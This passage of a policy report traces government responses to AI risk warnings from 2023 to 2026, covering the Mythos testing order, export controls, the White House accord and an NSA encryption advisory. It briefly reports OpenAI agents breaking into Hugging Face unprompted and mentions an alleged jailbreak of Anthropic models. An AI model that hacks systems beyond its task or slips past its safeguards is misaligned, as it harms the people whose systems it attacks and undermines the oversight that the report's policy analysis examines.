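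The warnings had a more visible effect in Britain. Eight days after the extinction statement, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. At Bletchley Park that November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union declared that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration was not binding, but Britain also turned an existing task force into the AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute, which provided the best independent check on Claude Mythos in 2026.

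President Joe Biden went further on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) used a 1950 defence law to make developers report the training of very large models and share their safety test results. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. No model known at the time had used that many, so the order placed little burden on companies at first.

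Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The emphasis had already begun to change. In *Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order*, Harris (2025) recalled her part in the 2023 summit and welcomed a new order to speed up the building of data centres. She argued that the United States had to remain the global leader in AI to achieve the vision she had set out at the summit.

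The European Union's AI Act contains the strongest rules of this period, including safety testing and incident reporting for the most powerful models. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, more than two years before the extinction statement, so the statement can't have caused the Act. Legislators added the rules for general-purpose models later, when both ChatGPT and the warnings were in the news, so it is hard to tell how much each influenced them.

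### Mythos and the June order

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos on 7 April 2026 quickly changed the Trump administration's plans. By early May, officials were considering whether to require government clearance before companies released certain models. The National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared the idea to the review of new drugs. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* mentions an early draft that would have made the process mandatory.

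The White House then prepared a voluntary version and invited AI executives to watch Trump sign it in late May. It cancelled the ceremony after Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks objected overnight. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) says Sacks reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted". Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. It allows the government up to 30 days with a model before release. The draft had allowed up to 90, and the companies had wanted 14.

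The process has three steps, according to the text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's secret communications and intercepts those of other countries, uses classified tests to decide whether a model is unusually good at hacking.
2. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
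3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who can use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

Agencies must also work with companies to find software flaws and distribute fixes. But the order explicitly creates no power to require a licence, so a developer can decline to take part. Altman said the order "gets the balance right". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called it a step in the right direction, but wanted the government to be able to block dangerous releases.

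According to *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026), an AFP report published by Geo News, concern about Mythos triggered the order. The order is therefore one of the clearest cases of a company's disclosure leading to government action, although its text mentions neither Mythos nor Anthropic. Its testing process covers only hacking, the danger Anthropic had described in detail, and does not address a permanent loss of human control.

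Outsiders know little about how the process works in practice. Officials finished the framework by 3 August, but the White House official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

### The models that Anthropic had to switch off

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out licences, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to keep them from foreign nationals, including its own staff abroad, and responded by switching off both models worldwide. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) links the restrictions to an alleged jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic said it had studied a demonstration and found only minor weaknesses, similar to those in other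 available models.

After two weeks, the department let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and it lifted the controls completely on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing future models, and report malicious activity. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes the controls as the first major use of American export law against AI models themselves rather than computer chips.

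OpenAI also limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners because the government asked it to. Altman accepted the need for testing but said he didn't like "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

Security may not have been the only reason for the action against Anthropic. Shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, warned that officials could use their say over trusted partners against companies they had quarrelled with. Because there is no public evidence about the jailbreak, outsiders can't judge whether the export order was a sensible precaution or part of this dispute.

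### Investigations after the summer's incidents

After the Hugging Face incident, Democratic committee leaders in the House asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026). When the 48 hours start depends on what counts as detection, since an OpenAI team had seen warning signs weeks before the company knew about the break-in.

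The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, opened an investigation into several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Baker Botts, links the investigation to the wave of break-ins by AI agents and expects the FTC to demand documents and testimony. However, Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the incident, so the disclosure may have added to the pressure without prompting the investigation.

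An investigation of this kind could make companies' safety statements more reliable. A company that tells customers it monitors every agent, when its records show it doesn't, may be deceiving them in the legal sense. But the threat of investigation also gives companies a reason to promise less, so that there are fewer promises they could be accused of breaking.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead where the law allows. The name therefore doesn't limit the accord to AI that surpasses humans.

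Each company promised four layers of control:

- monitoring of its models during training and use, especially for hacking, biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks it again
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that staff fix any problems.

The safety accord Trump signed with tech CEOs lets the companies choose their own auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets no single testing method. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no regulator enforces it. Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the text leaves open the possibility of making its steps law later.

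On 3 December, officials met the companies to agree on dates for the accord's commitments. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. Seven companies had already promised outside testing in 2023. The new deadlines at least let outsiders check whether each company has hired an auditor, though not whether the auditor is competent.

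Trump also set up a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the force must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which means by around the start of February 2027.

### Talks with China

Days before the accord, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government called them an "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

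The channel could be useful if something like the Hugging Face incident crossed a border. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, for example, Washington would need to tell Beijing quickly that nobody had ordered an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, published before the two presidents' meeting planned for 18 and 19 November, reported that the channel's value would depend on what counts as an incident and who answers the call. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought a treaty limiting AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

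### The case against slowing down

The Trump administration argues that the United States will be safer if it stays ahead in AI. CIO Dive reported that Trump promised in July 2025 to "do whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence". In his June 2026 order, he attributed the country's lead to talent and to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Models that find security flaws for criminals can also find them for defenders, so on this view the government should quickly get the best models to American hospitals and banks.

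A slowdown would also give China time to catch up. Trump said in May that he had withdrawn the first draft of his order because he didn't want a "blocker" to the American lead. Sacks called unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America" and included state legislatures among the obstacles.

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also warns that companies could use safety concerns to capture their regulators. He and Trump say the government can strictly enforce existing laws instead. In his June order, Trump told prosecutors to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

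The argument about China is the hardest to answer, because no American law can slow down a Chinese company. Its strength depends on how far ahead the United States is and how long a rule would delay American companies. If the lead were 12 months, a compulsory 30-day review would use up at most a twelfth of it, and less if developers kept working during the review. If the lead were only two months, the same review could use up half of it.

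Existing law is a weaker response to the companies' warnings. The main federal law against hacking punishes people who break in knowingly or intentionally, but nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. Punishing people afterward would also be useless if a disaster killed everyone.

The administration has not followed its own argument consistently. It delayed GPT-5.6 and had Anthropic withdraw two models, so it evidently accepts some delays when it thinks a model threatens national security. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records showing that the administration also approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers. More chips would help China catch up, though none of these had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the main chip involved.

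### State laws and the duty to disclose

American states have done more than Congress to turn company promises into legal duties. After vetoing California's Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts what to do instead, and they recommended more openness. In September 2025 he signed Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish safety policies and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

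New York followed in December 2025 with a law that requires developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours. It takes effect in January 2027. The National Law Review expects the laws of California, New York, Colorado, Texas and Illinois to keep setting the minimum that companies must meet.

These laws require some disclosures, which helps because companies would otherwise choose which incidents to disclose. They do little to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model that it has honestly described. The fines are also small for a company the size of Anthropic, which California can fine up to $1 million for a violation.

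The federal government has tried to override state rules on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on enforcing them. *Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium on AI Laws* (Lima-Strong, 2025) explains that many opponents of the ban cared about child safety and copyright. The vote is therefore weak evidence of senators' views on catastrophe. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court.

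### After the November elections

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 seats to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate. From January they will be able to compel executives to testify.

AI seems to have mattered more to voters than it had in the spring. In one exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, and voters passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Argument's poll had found only 6% naming AI among their top two issues, but that question was much more demanding. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so its result doesn't distinguish voters angry about their electricity bills from those who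 feared extinction.

New laws will still be difficult to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats need at least four Republicans. To override a Trump veto, they would need two-thirds of each chamber, which means winning over 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) points out that the election leaves Trump's existing orders in force, including the voluntary testing framework.

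Legislators have several proposals ready. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which she drafted with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement and would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, so the stronger bill may lose the Republican support it needs. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI safety group, which also plans to help Congress respond to incidents.

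Democrats also disagree among themselves about whether to create a special House committee on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become speaker, has not ruled it out, but some of the party's incoming committee leaders oppose it because it would take work away from their own committees.

### The encryption warning of December 2026

A December 2026 warning about encryption was far more specific than the warnings about extinction. Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much of it relies on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. Anyone can multiply 101 by 103 to get 10,403, but finding those two numbers from 10,403 takes longer, and real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long. RSA, a widely used method, depends on this problem, while elliptic curve cryptography, another common method, depends on a different one.

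Experts have long expected quantum computers, which use the physics of very small particles, to eventually solve both problems. The US government has therefore published new standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should resist these computers.

On 30 November Anthropic announced that an unreleased Claude model had found a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new standards. Outside cryptographers thought the attack had little practical importance. Two days later the NSA said that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting encryption already in use. According to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a US official told the Wall Street Journal that these were different from the discovery Anthropic had published.

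In its first statement, the NSA wrote that this threat, alongside existing concerns about quantum computers, was "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. In a second statement, signed with two other federal bodies, it wrote that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Reuters said it "was unable to reconcile" the two statements, in a report carried by the Hindustan Times.

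Both statements could be true, because an attack might need enormous computing power or work against only some systems, and so be neither immediate nor widespread. But the NSA also says that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. A method that becomes practical in 2032 therefore already threatens a diplomatic message that must stay secret until 2050, though it hardly matters for a card payment made this morning. Without knowing what the companies found, outsiders can't tell whether this is what the NSA meant.

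The companies sounded more alarmed. *Tech giants join U.S. in urgent encryption warning* (Sabin and Olson, 2026) reports that late on 2 December, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly urged organisations to adopt the new standards "as soon as possible". Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be vulnerable. The next day, according to the White House, AI companies joined officials in repeating that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat.

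This warning had a particular audience that could act on it, unlike the extinction statement. The NSA told the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to list where they use vulnerable encryption, specify the new standards when they buy equipment, and replace hardware where necessary (MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* gives the full list). CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* adds that they should isolate and monitor systems they can't fix at once.

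The shift to post-quantum cryptography was already under way, which made a quick response easier. The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns* reports that Trump had moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030 earlier in the year. From 1 January 2027, new equipment for national security systems must use the post-quantum methods. NSA (2026) had announced further steps on 1 October.

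Anthropic's published attack raises a small doubt about the newer cryptographic methods. Experts told Fortune that organisations should still move to them, because the older methods are much easier for a quantum computer to break. Some recommended combining several methods and building systems that can switch to another one if necessary.

Official guidance came within two days of Anthropic's publication, though the companies have not said when they made their private reports. It is not yet known how many organisations will follow the advice. ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports that experts think current encryption isn't broken. A hospital with old equipment and little money may therefore decide to wait to upgrade.

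### How much did the warnings cause?

The table below compares the main cases by how far the government's response went, from a statement to an enforced rule. The delay is the time between the warning and the response, and does not show that the warning caused the response.

| Warning or trigger | What it asked for | What followed | Delay | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | A global priority, but no particular measure | White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 weeks | Voluntary commitment |
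| The same | The same | Biden's order, October 2023 | 5 months | Binding rule, revoked in January 2025 |
| The same | The same | Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | 5 months | Statement |
| Altman's Senate testimony, May 2023 | Licences for powerful models | California's SB 53, September 2025 | 28 months | Binding rule, without licences |
| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | Time for defenders to fix their software | Trump's testing order, June 2026 | 8 weeks | Voluntary commitment |
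| Alleged jailbreak of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Not public | Export order, June 2026 | Not public | Enforced rule, lifted after 18 days |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | Government support for tools to pace AI | US–China talks and incident channel, September 2026 | 8 weeks | Statement |
| The same | The same | White House accord, September 2026 | 9 weeks | Voluntary commitment |
| Private reports of weak encryption, 2026 | A faster move to new standards | NSA advisory, December 2026 | Not public | Statement, with an existing binding rule for national security systems |

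Trump's June order and the NSA's advisory are the responses most clearly linked to a company's disclosure. Both followed a technical finding about computer security. Incidents probably explain other responses better than disclosures do. House Democrats asked for reports of incidents, and the accord's signatories promised to stop their models from hacking, which OpenAI's agents had done in July. The accord does not address the pace of development, which was the subject of the staff letter.

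Even in the clearest cases, it is uncertain whether the warning led to the government's action. If Anthropic had said nothing about Mythos, officials might have learned of its abilities from their own tests or from an attack. The table also leaves out warnings that no government acted on, as does the earlier set of cases on recombinant DNA, ozone and tobacco.

### Do the lessons from earlier technologies fit?

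Experience with earlier technologies suggests that publicizing a risk leads to action when someone asks for a specific step, the people who must change can afford it, an authority can enforce it, delay hurts those who resist, and independent people can check the danger.

The encryption warning fits fairly well because the NSA named specific steps, a substitute exists, and the government can refuse to buy equipment that lacks it. The longer the switch takes, the more messages adversaries can store. But independent experts can't check the discovery while it remains secret, so the public has to trust the NSA and the companies.

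SB 53 also meets these conditions. It requires specific steps, most of which the leading companies were already taking, and California can fine companies that don't comply. But it took 28 months, so meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee speed.

Biden's order is harder to explain, because it imposed a binding rule within five months of the extinction statement, which asked for no particular step and described a danger that nobody could test. Interest in ChatGPT and months of work inside the government probably explain the order better than the statement does, and the order was also easy to obey.

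The export order fits this pattern least well. No company had asked for it, it was expensive for Anthropic, and the public couldn't examine the evidence. The Commerce Department could act anyway because it already had the legal power, as the National Institutes of Health did after the warning about recombinant DNA. An agency with that power may need little else, whereas Congress has to assemble a majority first.

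The White House accord sets out specific steps that large companies can easily afford, but it gives nobody the authority to enforce them. If one of the six companies has no outside auditor on 1 January 2027, the public may find out, but nobody can fine the company under the accord.
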